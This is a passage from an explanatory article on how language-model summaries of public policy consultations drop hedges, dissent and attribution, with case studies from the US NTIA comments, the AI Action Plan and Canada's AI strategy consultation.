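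One of the paper's examples, translated repeatedly through Thai, also shows people's roles changing. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined $50,000, so the car's value had become the amount of the fine. By the fiftieth round, the bus was the victim and received the money as compensation. In a policy debate, the same kind of error could turn a company that opposed a rule into one that had asked for it.

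Mohamed and colleagues reduced the drift with stricter instructions and a lower temperature. With the temperature near zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Preserving hedges may require a different approach, since this one backfired in Belem and colleagues' tests of certainty.

### A council vote, retold 100 times

The 2026 study by Ghafouri and Ferrara is the closest to a policy debate. They wrote a 195-word news story in which the Riverside city council votes 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on three libraries. Councilman Robert Tran votes against it because he considers the timetable unrealistic and expects the budget to grow. They gave the story to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. They ran 100 of these chains, each with 100 retellings.

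On average, about nine of the 26 tracked details survived, and the story shrank to roughly 50 words. The name of the city always survived. Half of the hedges and half of the speakers' claims were gone after one retelling, and quotations lasted at most three. The final versions therefore described a decision with little of the argument about it. Only 1% of people who read a final version could identify the councilman who had objected.

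A second text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 retellings, fewer than one of the three remained on average. The test was crude, since it counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, but the form of the text also changed, with frameworks and pillars replacing phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". This flattens a disagreement between people into a list of considerations that nobody in particular holds.

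In debates about housing and a controversial campus speaker, retelling preserved arguments for and against about equally well. But arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their core ideas, while weaker ones kept 14%. In the housing text, the environmental case for denser building kept 34% when it was the only argument and 14% when it appeared with three others. A summary of many submissions may therefore lose more of a respondent's unusual reason than a summary of that respondent's submission alone.

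Ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to absolutely sure, all converged on moderate confidence as they were retold. In a policy debate, the same drift would make a tentative proposal sound firmer and a firm demand sound softer, so the two sides would sound closer than they are.

Readers noticed some of these changes and missed others. They rated the retold campus debate 4.5 out of 7 for fairness to both sides, compared with 6.5 for the original. But they found the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals, and their level of confidence more appropriate.

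All of these findings come from one model, which was allowed to choose what was important. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, instead told models to pass on complete work briefs, each with twelve facts, over six steps. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format, and all of them when it was also told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. A very small model kept only 61 to 82%. Much of the loss in the other experiments may therefore come from asking for a shorter text, and people also lose things when they shorten texts. Nobody has yet put people and current models through the same long chain of policy summaries, so these results don't establish amplification.

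### Why the first retelling counts most

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, a third of the details survived 100 retellings, and most of the loss came within the first 20. If every retelling lost a tenth of what was left, practically nothing would survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also saw most of the change in ChatGPT's first summary, and Zeng's strong model lost little overall, most of it at the first step. None of the three experiments fits the assumption that each retelling causes a constant, independent loss. Once a model has shortened a text in its usual way, it tends to change little when it retells that text again.

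A message can keep becoming more certain after the first retelling. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came at the first step. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences from X-ray reports more certain after one step and 40% after five. The X-ray reports contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words, so later paraphrases may have had more left to remove. A policy submission full of "may" and "consider" could keep becoming more certain in the same way.

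Later steps also rarely repair an early mistake. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third step of the small model's chains. Three steps later, 83 to 100% of the chains still had the wrong name, depending on the format, which is about how often the right name survived in matching chains. A model that sees only the previous version cannot detect the error. So if a first summary credits a proposal to the wrong group, even faithful summaries of that summary will repeat the mistake, and so will every briefing based on it. Ten briefings that agree may therefore be only one piece of evidence. Checking the first summary against the original would prevent more errors than checking the last one against the summary before it.

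### Does paraphrase drift toward the quotable?

Retelling may turn a careful position into a slogan if people mainly remember catchy wording. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) examined what makes wording memorable. They went through about 1,000 film scripts and took some 2,200 lines that users of the film site IMDb had listed as memorable. They paired each with an unlisted line of the same length that the same character spoke at about the same point in the film. This rules out the possibility that a line is famous only because of its speaker or scene.

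The memorable line used less common words in about 60% of the pairs, although its grammar was at least as ordinary. Memorable lines also tended to be more general, with fewer pronouns such as "he" and "they", more instances of "a" and "an", and more present-tense verbs. These features make a line easier to reuse elsewhere. Advertising slogans, such as "Quality never goes out of style", showed most of these traits even more strongly.

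Memorable lines tend to be general enough to reuse and to contain improbable words. Models drift toward generality: Peters and Chin-Yee found that they produce present-tense generalisations, which are easier to reuse than the original findings. But models usually produce probable words, which makes their retellings less memorable. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling chains, quotations were among the first things lost, and the most emotional posts dropped about three points on a seven-point scale of intensity.

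None of the experiments with model chains measured whether later versions were more memorable, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tested neither retelling nor language models. These studies therefore provide no evidence that models select for quotable wording. The chains do suggest a drift toward general, bland wording. That can be a problem for attribution too, since a sentence like "the group supports a balanced framework for oversight" would fit almost any group in the debate.

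## Comments on AI accountability in the United States, 2023

An early attempt to summarise real policy submissions with language models lost detail in much the same way. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems and received more than 1,400 comments. In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, the AI company Imbue counted 1,262 from individuals and the rest from 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 non-profits, 27 academic groups, a congressman and a Senate committee.

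Imbue then used GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading language models of 2023, to find out what the individuals had said. Imbue had a stake in the debate because it develops AI agents, and its own comment, *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, opposed licences for AI systems and a new AI agency "at this stage". But it published its code and a long account of what went wrong, so outsiders can judge the work.

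### From summaries to yes-or-no questions

Imbue first asked the models to summarise the submissions. *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* explains that Imbue stopped because the summaries "often hid important content" and did not accurately reflect the commenters' concerns. This is the developers' judgment, as Imbue published no error rate for the summaries. Still, they had good reason to prefer summaries, which would have saved them a lot of work.

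They replaced the summaries with 15 fixed questions about each submission, which the model could answer yes, no or unsure. The questions included whether the author worked in a creative field, described a personal harm from AI, called for regulation, or expressed concern about job loss, copyright, loss of privacy, or out-of-control AI systems.

A model that summarizes submissions may select different topics to mention for each one. Asking the same questions about every submission keeps the topics consistent. It also makes errors easier to find, because anyone who has read a submission can mark a "yes" right or wrong.

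Imbue revised the questions over several rounds. One originally asked about "loss of privacy or misuse of personal or restricted data", and Imbue shortened it to loss of privacy because long, detailed questions confused both people and models. Imbue also tried a five-point scale but could not define "some concern" precisely. It split "What does the author do for a living?" into two questions, one about artists and one about programmers.

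Recording each comment as a yes or no loses the strength of the position and most of its content. In *The need for trust*, Imbue reports that three quarters of the individual commenters called for AI regulation. Some of them may have wanted a law on copyright and others a halt to AI development, but each is counted as a "yes".

### How Imbue checked the answers

Imbue dropped 64 of the individual comments, mostly duplicates and very short or very long texts, which left 1,198. GPT-4 answered each question about each comment at least three times, and Imbue used the most common answer.

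To test these answers, Imbue's staff chose 18 submissions and agreed on the correct answers, which they called the gold set. They made sure that every question had at least one "yes" and one "no" among the 18. They also recruited 406 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to answer the same questions. These people covered 929 submissions in batches of six, and three people rated each batch.

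GPT-4 matched the gold answers slightly more often than the raters did, though the difference may be due to chance. Both made more false positives than false negatives, meaning that they more often misattributed a concern to an author than missed one the author had expressed. Imbue saw the opposite bias with some earlier prompts and with a different model, so language models do not always err in this direction.

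False positives distort the counts of rare concerns most. Suppose 5% of commenters raise a concern, and a model finds all of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The model would report about 8%, overstating the share by more than half. If 50% of commenters raise the concern, the same error rate gives 51.5%, a difference few readers would notice.

Asking three times helps only with random slips. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of two or more wrong answers out of three would be

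3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or about 3%. But a model that misreads a comment once will often misread it the same way again, especially at the low temperature that Imbue used. A general lean towards "yes" would survive the vote.

Imbue also asked the models to reason about each question before answering, which made the results worse. The models cited evidence that was not in the submission and then credited authors with worries they had never mentioned. When Imbue also had the models criticise their own reasoning, the share of "unsure" answers rose sharply. Simply asking the question worked as well as these methods or better. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are long out of date, and the result may not hold for current models, which reason much better. It still shows why any quotation or reason a model gives for its answer needs checking against the text.

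The test was also easier than it appears from the numbers. Imbue kept only questions on which people agreed about the 18 gold submissions, then adjusted its prompts until the models did well on the same 18. A fairer test would have then tested the models on new submissions. Imbue also gave the human raters an advantage by excluding anyone whose answers strayed too far from the gold set or from the other raters.

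Raters agreed most about whether a commenter was an artist or a programmer, and least about whether the commenter feared that AI would lack human values or behave uncontrollably. The human baseline is therefore least reliable for the concerns that divide people most in debates about AI risk.

### What "supports regulation" leaves out

In the Guardian, the philosopher Seth Lazar gave an example of a misleading summary. Google's comment to the NTIA supported regulation, by which it meant risk regulation, but a summary mentioned the support without that qualification. Imbue's published accounts of its project do not include the example, so it rests on Lazar's report.

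Risk regulation sets stricter requirements for AI systems that could do more harm. Imbue objects that this approach relies on impact assessments and companies' internal precautions at the expense of individual rights and the ability to sue. Someone who favours risk regulation may well oppose a stricter law, so an official who reads only that Google supports regulation could wrongly expect it to support such a law.

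Press accounts of Google's comment fit Lazar's description of it. Torres reports in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability* that Google recommended a risk-based approach, with documentation and independent assessments for high-risk systems, and did not want new rules to hinder services such as Search and Maps. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* describes Google's proposal as combining "limited, risk-based" government policies with self-regulation and technical standards. According to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*, Google wanted a central agency like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to inform each sector's existing regulators, "rather than a 'Department of A.I.'"

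Other companies' comments would also fit the words "supports regulation".

| Commenter | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Google | Existing regulators in charge, NIST as adviser, extra duties for high-risk systems |
| Microsoft | Licences for the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and a public registry of high-risk systems |
| OpenAI | Registration and licences for future, highly capable models |
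| Imbue | Outside evaluation of powerful systems and the power to shut them down, but no licences for now |

Summarizing all four as "AI companies support regulation" would be accurate but nearly useless, because it would omit their disagreement about who should regulate and whether a company should need permission to build a model.

Searching for the missing word would not solve the problem, because a comment can use a term to argue against the idea. Imbue found the exact term "risk-based" in the comments of 20 corporations. Nineteen were in favour of the idea, and the other, Imbue itself, argued against it. Similarity scores between texts have the same weakness.

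Journalists reported these comments differently too. Torres wrote that OpenAI supports the development of licensing requirements, while Search Engine Journal wrote that OpenAI suggested such requirements "may be necessary". The second version is weaker, and a reader of only one article would not know about the other version.

### How the NTIA's own staff reported the comments

The NTIA published its findings in March 2024, nine months after the comment period closed. Goodman (2024) states in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* that an NTIA employee read every comment. She was the report's principal author, and agency staff helped draft it.

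Goodman devotes a chapter to areas of "significant commenter agreement" but warns at the start that there were also significant disagreements. She attributes the views in the chapter to a "significant plurality (if not majority)", a vague but honest description of their support. She also separates the agency's opinions from the commenters' with phrases such as "NTIA concludes" and "in NTIA's view". An aggregate summary without such phrases can easily attribute the government's view to the public.

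Goodman reports three camps on whether companies should have to submit to audits and similar checks. Many commenters insisted on mandatory measures and others thought voluntary commitments would be enough, with "plenty of commenters in between". She names members of the opposing camps in footnotes, usually with a page reference to their submissions. For example, she places the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the AI company Anthropic on the mandatory side, and the US Chamber of Commerce on the voluntary side. She does not say how large each camp was, but readers can check her placement of the named commenters against their submissions.

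Some positions do not fit neatly into one camp. Goodman lists OpenAI among the supporters of voluntary commitments in one footnote, and in another describes it as considering a requirement for risk assessments before a model's release. Both footnotes can be right if OpenAI wanted different rules for different models, but anyone who saw only the first would think OpenAI opposed mandatory rules.

The NTIA's report also left out part of Google's position. In the main text, Goodman writes that the comments showed interest in more federal capacity to deal with AI across sectors. The supporting footnote cites Google's proposal to rely on existing regulators with guidance from NIST, alongside Microsoft's endorsement of a new regulator and Credo AI's suggestion of a new federal agency or a Cabinet-level post. The sentence is true of all three companies, and the footnote gives most of Google's position,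 but neither mentions that Google argued against a new department. A person with the whole record at hand thus also wrote a sentence too general to show what Google wanted, though her readers, unlike those of the summary Lazar described, could follow the reference.

Summaries can also omit dissent. Goodman writes that commenters "generally support" matching a system's obligations to its risks, and the footnote lists 20 supporters but nobody with doubts, although Imbue had criticised risk regulation in its comment. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but readers can't tell from it whether any commenters disagreed, or why.

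Goodman and Imbue both found that copyright was among the most common concerns in the individual comments. Goodman reports that about 47% of individuals were alarmed about the use of copyrighted works to train AI. She also found that individuals doubted the credibility of the people who build AI and those who make policy about it. None of Imbue's 15 questions covers that doubt, so its model could have answered them all correctly and still missed a major theme. Imbue partly guarded against this by asking its human raters whether an author raised any other concern. A fixed list of questions can improve faithfulness, but its coverage depends on whoever wrote it.

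Goodman's report is a useful human comparison, but it gives no error rate, so it isn't a strict human baseline. The task was also different, because she had months and many pages, while a model usually has to produce a paragraph in seconds.

### The 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on a national plan for AI, and in April it published 10,068 of them. Meyers (2025) reports in *Listening at Scale* that his system processed all of them, about 4.5 million words, in about 90 minutes, whereas Imbue's final run had taken about eight hours for some 1,200 comments.

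In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the comments by type of organisation and by "worldview". The model had to choose two of six worldviews for each comment. Accelerationists want fast development with few rules, while responsible AI advocates stress fairness and accountability. Open AI innovators favour open-source models and shared data, and safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risks. The "public interest AI" label covers people who put rights and public welfare first, and national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

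Before the full analysis, the researchers compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99% of the time for type of organisation and about 85% for worldview. If the worldview rate held for the whole collection, the two models' worldview labels would differ on some 1,500 comments. The researchers then refined their instructions to reduce such errors.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, because both may follow the same poor instruction. The final prompt instructed Gemini to choose "national security hawk" for any comment that emphasised American leadership in AI as a matter of international competition. A university that asked for research money to keep America ahead could get that label. A second model given the same prompt would probably choose the same label, which would still misdescribe the university. Gemini could also use the submitter's name,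 which may affect how a model interprets a comment.

The six labels also didn't cover people who simply oppose AI. Carvão and colleagues found 463 responses without a valid second label, and many of these dismissed AI as theft or hype or wanted to stop its development. The researchers describe this group openly, but they had Gemini discard another 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of their examples begins "AI has no place in the future of America". That comment proposes no particular law, but it opposes AI, and leaving out enough comments like it would make the public look friendlier to AI than it was.

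Carvão and colleagues corrected a few labels by hand, including one for a Microsoft engineer whose personal comment Gemini had assigned to "Big Tech", even though the prompt limited that label to people speaking on a company's behalf. They also studied 45 responses in depth, and there they report, with page numbers, that Google wanted rules proportionate to the risks in each field, the qualification missing from Lazar's example. Their account of the method mentions no random sample of comments that people had labelled independently, so it gives no estimate of how many errors remain among the other labels.

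Meyers, who works at Microsoft, had models write a summary of each comment, along with its recommendations, stance and several scores. He tried six models on a random 5% of the comments and had one of them, OpenAI's o1, judge the results. He then chose GPT-4.1 for the summaries and o3 for the scores. He spot-checked early results but reports no systematic comparison with human readers. He describes the evaluation as quick and says he would use more reliable tools in a larger organisation.

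Meyers's spot checks showed that the models gave many short, angry comments from individuals low marks for accuracy and argument, so anyone who sorted by those marks would have overlooked them. He added a score for passion to keep them visible. Carvão and colleagues had filtered out some such comments, so the two analyses could give different impressions of public opinion.

Meyers's prompt at first asked for an excerpt "quoted directly from the text". The final version allowed one or two sentences "quoted or paraphrased from the response", in a field still called an excerpt. This change matters for attribution because anyone who later puts a sentence from that field in quotation marks may be quoting the model instead of the commenter. Software could check each excerpt by searching the comment for its exact words, but only if the prompt requires a direct quotation.

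## Canada's AI strategy consultation and its AI-assisted summary

The Canadian government used language models to analyse the public's comments on AI policy, and put some of the models' wording into its official report. In the United States, it was outsiders who used models to analyse such comments.

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal innovation ministry, asked the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities and non-profits, who wrote 32 reports. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), published in early February, summarizes the answers and reports.

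The ministry also published the experts' reports in full, so anyone can compare them with the government's account of the expert advice. It released a dataset of the public answers as well, which others could later audit statistically.

### What the 90% success rate measures

The ministry ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that detects topics and sentiment, and through its own "classification pipeline". The pipeline used four language models (Claude Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini Flash from Google, Command A from Cohere and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI) to clean up the answers and sort them into a taxonomy of themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and outside researchers suggested how to look for minority opinions. The ministry analysed the task force reports in the same way.

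The pipeline also produced plain-language summaries. The ministry says it paraphrased some of this text in its report and took some "directly", but it does not mark which sentences came from a model.

According to the ministry, the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the ministry did not explain what it counted as a success. A rate of exactly 90% would put about 6,460 of the 64,600 answers in the wrong category. The overall rate can also hide a much lower success rate for unusual views. If 60 of 1,000 respondents rejected all new AI rules, a pipeline that miscategorized all 60 and no one else would still have a 94% success rate.

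Even if every answer were sorted correctly, the report could still misrepresent respondents. Suppose one respondent wrote "Pass a strict AI law now" and another wrote "Pass no AI law, because existing laws are enough". Both answers belong under "regulation of AI", but summarizing them as "Respondents called for regulation of AI" would misattribute a position to the second respondent. The ministry also labelled answers by sentiment, but that may not distinguish opposing positions, since "I worry that AI will hurt workers" and "I worry that an AI law will hurt firms" are both negative.

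Narrower categories, such as "wants a binding law" and "wants no new law", would separate the two positions. "Specific intents" may mean categories of this kind, but the ministry did not list them in its summary. Whoever wrote the prose still had to decide whether to mention both positions. The 90% figure applies only to the sorting, not to that decision.

The success rate is even less informative about the task force experts' reports. A survey answer may make one point, but these reports average about 11 pages, and each contains many proposals with their own conditions. The ministry gives no separate success rate for the reports.

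### An "illusion of consensus"

The law professor Michael Geist compared the ministry's account of the expert reports with his own summaries. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he argues that the ministry "consistently softened" direct advice into "government-speak", which made divided experts appear to agree.

Geist's most important example is regulation. Nearly all the experts thought people must trust AI before they will adopt it, but some wanted new rules quickly and others warned against broad ones. Geist says these disagreements "largely disappear" from the official summary. He also says the experts blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for holding Canada back, but the ministry acknowledged none of this. According to Geist, some experts saw the shortage of Canadian investment as a structural problem, while the ministry mentioned it only indirectly and avoided the political choices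 involved.

Geist also used chatbots for his comparison. He uploaded the 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and the areas of disagreement. A model asked for disagreements will report more of them than one asked for common themes, so the difference between his summaries and the ministry's could come partly from his request.

He published ChatGPT's answer as *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), so readers can see how closely he followed it. In ChatGPT's summary, some experts caution that premature or overly broad regulation "risks slowing deployment", putting Canadian firms at a disadvantage and regulating systems that Canada does not control. In his article about how the government softened its experts' advice, Geist makes the same three points in the same order and in nearly the same words, but he presents the risk as a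 certainty, writing that overly broad regulation "will slow deployment".

ChatGPT also softened the dispute over regulation by calling it a "sequencing disagreement rather than opposition to regulation itself", meaning the experts differed only about what should come first. But at least one expert wanted no new AI regulations.

### What the experts wrote about regulation

Taylor Owen, who heads a research centre on technology and democracy at McGill University, wanted binding law. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) calls for "moving beyond voluntary ethics frameworks and industry self-regulation". He proposes a Digital Safety Commission that would audit algorithms, order companies to change their practices and impose penalties. Companies would have to assess the risks of their systems before and after release, and would have stronger duties towards children.

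Daniel Debow chairs Build Canada, a group that campaigns for pro-business policies. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in his submission he advised Solomon not to revive a failed AI bill and to "avoid new regulations" because they could discourage companies from adopting AI. He said the government should apply existing privacy and security laws instead. If it had to regulate, he wanted the rules to be "clear and lightweight" and ready within six months. He gave the same advice in a memo for Build Canada, covered in *Build Canada's Debow calls for no new regulations* (Hemmadi, 2025).

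Owen and Debow both think that Canada can start without a general AI law, and both recommend using "existing" frameworks. But Owen's "existing" frameworks are two earlier bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, which the government would have to amend and reintroduce. A summary saying "Experts recommended existing frameworks over a general AI law" would match the wording of both reports but hide the fact that only Owen wants a new regulator.

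Other members took positions in between. The table draws on Owen's report and Hemmadi's article, and for Mary Wells it also uses the University of Waterloo's *Don’t let kids use risky AI models, Dean Wells urges government* (2026).

| Task force member | Advice on regulation |
|---|---|
| Taylor Owen, McGill University | A new commission with the power to audit and penalise companies |
| Doyin Adeyemi, law student | Bans on some uses of AI, and a new commission to monitor compliance |
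| Mary Wells, engineering dean | Rules that depend on the level of risk, and compulsory labels on chatbots and AI-made media |
| Joelle Pineau, Cohere | Existing laws and rules for each sector, with a new government unit to coordinate them |
| Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology firms | No sweeping AI rules at this point |
| Daniel Debow, Build Canada | No new AI regulations, or light ones if the government must have some |

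The ministry covers the experts' views on this subject in two paragraphs headed "Safe AI systems and public trust". It reports that several experts called for oversight mechanisms such as "transparent dashboards, trust labels and independent auditing platforms". It also finds "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks". The section ends with a "holistic approach, combining robust regulation with proactive public engagement".

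These paragraphs omit the advice against new rules. They also soften Owen's proposal, because an "auditing platform" need not have any power to punish a company. They combine "robust," which suits Owen's position, with "streamlined," which suits Debow's, to describe a single plan that neither man proposed. On regulation, the experts' own positions support Geist's charge of flattening.

The ministry had asked Debow to write about adoption and Bergen about scaling up companies, but its passages on those themes also leave out their advice against new AI rules. The four people it assigned to safety and trust, Owen, Adeyemi, Wells and Pineau, disagreed with one another too. Owen wanted a new regulator for social media and consumer AI, while Pineau would have left the rules to the departments that already oversee each sector.

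### Speed, capital and grants

Geist's charge is weaker on the subject of speed. The ministry reports that experts wanted to overcome "bureaucratic" obstacles, outdated IT systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" in government, and to simplify funding so that companies could grow faster. It also mentions gaps in the permit process for infrastructure. Readers can tell from this that the experts held the government partly responsible for delays, but the ministry left out their alarm. For example, Adam Keating, who runs the software company CoLab, wrote that "velocity will be the most critical factor in who wins".

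Geist also says the ministry blurred the experts' main diagnosis, that Canada is good at research but bad at turning it into products and companies. The ministry reports that "nearly all" of the experts wanted to bridge the gap between research and the market. But it gives each of its eight themes about the same space, so the problem the experts considered most serious doesn't stand out.

His example about capital is stronger. According to Hemmadi's *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (2026), the investor Patrick Pichette wanted to require Canada's eight largest pension funds to put 1% of their assets into a new technology fund over five years. Michael Serbinis, head of the health company League, preferred to attract pension funds and banks with tax credits. Whether to force pension funds to invest is a political choice, since the money belongs to future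 pensioners. The ministry's account of the expert reports mentions "refined tax and venture capital frameworks" but not pension funds.

Geist adds that some experts wanted the government to stop relying on grants and buy from young companies instead. He is partly right that the ministry "simply doesn't engage with the issue". The ministry reports wide support for the government as an early customer, but it lists better procurement alongside simpler funding and performance-based grants, and does not mention that some experts considered grants harmful. James Neufeld, who runs the company Samdesk, wrote that grants often tie up talented people in "zombie" companies. The invented summary of six submissions on licensing similarly made alternatives to a licence look like additions to it.

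### A reporter reads all 348 pages

*We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, provides a check that doesn't depend on a chatbot. Reporter Josh Scott read all 348 pages and found that the experts' diagnosis was "remarkably consistent" but that their remedies varied and sometimes conflicted. He listed about three ideas from each member under that person's name, so readers can see who wanted what.

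Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, also read the 32 reports and reached the same conclusion. He described some of the disagreements as "genuinely different theories" of what Canada should prioritise. The two readings may not be fully independent, because BetaKit had quoted Khan's phrase "remarkably consistent" two days before Scott used it. But Hemmadi, who writes for another publication, also found the task force divided on "how—or even if" Canada should make new rules. ChatGPT's summary for Geist likewise described agreement about the problem and a split over regulation. Geist's method was weak, but his main conclusion about the remedies matches what people who read the reports found.

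Scott's list has gaps and distortions too. It omits Bergen's warning against sweeping AI rules. In the entry for Debow, the point about regulation starts with his advice to keep AI rules "clear and lightweight". In Hemmadi's account, Debow preferred no new rules and offered that advice only in case the government insisted on regulating. A reader of BetaKit would probably conclude that he wanted light new rules. Here a human summarizer softened a position despite having read every page and having no apparent reason to please the government.

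### Where the ministry did report disagreement

The ministry does report some conflicts. It states that "stakeholders were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". It also reports that many members of the public expected an AI bubble, and that many were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation and penalties.

However, all of this appears in the part about the public, so it doesn't address Geist's complaint about the experts. Pixel Envy's blog post *Engagements on Canada’s Next A.I. Strategy* calls the sentence about a divided public "entirely accurate" but says it suggests that the two sides carry similar weight. The ministry gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the split was 50 to 50 or 90 to 10.

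At least one expert, Bergen, seemed content with the summary. Digital Journal quotes him as saying that the consultation "reflects a real effort to understand" AI's place in the economy and public policy. His comment is about the government's broad approach and doesn't address how the ministry reported his advice on regulation.

The ministry makes its strongest claim of agreement in its conclusion, where it reports "general consensus among participants" about what makes the public trust AI. Its list includes openness, accountability and strong governance, backed by audits, AI literacy programmes and certification standards. Much of the ministry's wording here comes from the earlier passage on the public's answers, where the ministry did not call it a consensus. That passage also included the demand for strict regulation and penalties, which the conclusion omits. The ministry attributes the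 milder part to "participants" in general, including the task force.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa calls this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. She notes that certification, audits and literacy programmes are little more than self-regulation unless they are backed by law. She also says the conclusion mentions regulation only in terms of clarity and streamlining. That is slightly too harsh, because the conclusion keeps a call for "strict liability laws" in its paragraph on infrastructure and security.

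The ministry shortened the findings again for its web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, which combines the public's and the task force's views in one list of instructions, such as "Establish clear regulations and sector-specific standards". Readers cannot tell from this list that a task force member had advised against new regulations.

The government released its finished strategy in June 2026. *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy chooses flexibility over rules* (Durell, Emery and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strategy does not revive the failed AI bill. The strategy promises to pursue the opportunities in AI while being candid about the concerns. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the ministry calls this "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". That description attributes a single view to Canadians, although the public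 and the experts were each divided among themselves.

### Models, officials or the usual form of such reports?

The ministry describes its models' task as reading the submissions to "identify common themes". If the prompts asked for that, the models may have dropped the disagreements because they were following instructions, and the people who wrote the instructions would share the blame. Models can report disagreements, since ChatGPT identified the split over regulation when Geist asked about them. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated retelling by a model turned competing perspectives into frameworks and pillars. The "holistic approach" in the ministry's passage on trust resembles this language, but officials wrote in this style long before they had language models.

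The officials who edited the report could also have removed the disagreements. They had a motive, since a minister can more easily present a strategy as what the country wants if nobody seems to have opposed it. BetaKit noticed that many of the findings echoed what Solomon and the prime minister had advocated before the consultation, and Scassa points out that people spin things without any help from AI. But Debow's advice would have supported the government's later decision against a general AI law, so officials who were cutting only what was inconvenient would have had a reason to keep it. They may have left it out to keep their options open, or may never have seen it in the models' output.

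Some of the flattening probably comes from the form of the report. The ministry chose its eight themes before anyone had answered, gave most of them two paragraphs and named no speakers. Its questions also encouraged lists of measures. For example, it asked which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms are needed", which assumes that some are. Critics objected to the survey while the consultation was still open, and *Open letter on Canada’s AI strategy* (2025) asked the ministry to rewrite it to be "more legitimate and unbiased".

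A government summary can still show disagreement. Goodman's report for the NTIA described three camps on compulsory audits and named members of the opposing ones, though it had far more room to do so than Canada's summary.

The ministry could largely settle the question by publishing its prompts, categories and successive drafts. An investigator could then trace one piece of advice, such as Debow's "avoid new regulations", and find where it disappeared. Attard-Frost writes in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the prompts, classification criteria and review procedures remain unclear, and that it is also unclear which parts of the text a model wrote.

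| Where the advice is missing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| From the categories | The sorting, or a taxonomy with no place for it |
| From the models' summaries, but not from the categories | The models, or the instructions they received |
| From the published report, but not from the models' summaries | The officials who edited it |

Measuring the effect of the form would take an experiment, because the form shapes every stage and the records would not isolate its effect. Outsiders could run one today, since all 32 reports are public. Experienced officials working without AI and several models would each summarise the reports under the same eight headings and in the same space. Half of each group would look for common themes, and the other half for themes and disagreements. If the officials also left out Debow's advice, the models would not be the main cause. If the officials kept it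 and the models dropped it under the same instructions, that would be evidence of amplification.

The ministry doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Geist. Its summary already included a caveat near the end that its statements are "not relaying a granular view of the consultations themselves". That would justify leaving out Pichette's percentages or the details of Owen's commission, but not claiming "general consensus", because whether people agreed is more than a detail.

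## Measuring who was left out of the Canadian summaries

Outsiders could also check the Canadian ministry's account of the public's answers. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the answers on two of the eight themes, education and trust, with what the ministry wrote about them. He released this audit in April, and a later revision reversed its best-known result.

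The audit covers 5,253 records, with 2,496 on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. They come from 2,861 participants, 2,392 of whom answered on both themes. Each record combines one person's answers to up to three questions. Mahajan removed records that were in French, off-topic or shorter than five words. The length rule may have excluded some of the bluntest opposition, since a response like "Ban it" has only two words.

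### One response and six sentences

The ministry's summary of each theme has six sentences. Mahajan computed an embedding for every record and every sentence, and then gave each record a **coverage score**, which is its highest cosine similarity to any of the six:

*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*eᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the embedding of response *i* and *sⱼ* is the embedding of sentence *j*. Suppose a parent wrote, "Keep AI out of primary schools. Children need to learn to think for themselves first." The table lists the subject of each of the ministry's six sentences on education, with an invented value for the sentence's similarity to the parent's response.

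| Subject of the summary sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two approaches to building skills | 0.33 |
| Schools, colleges and universities | 0.47 |
| Equal access | 0.24 |
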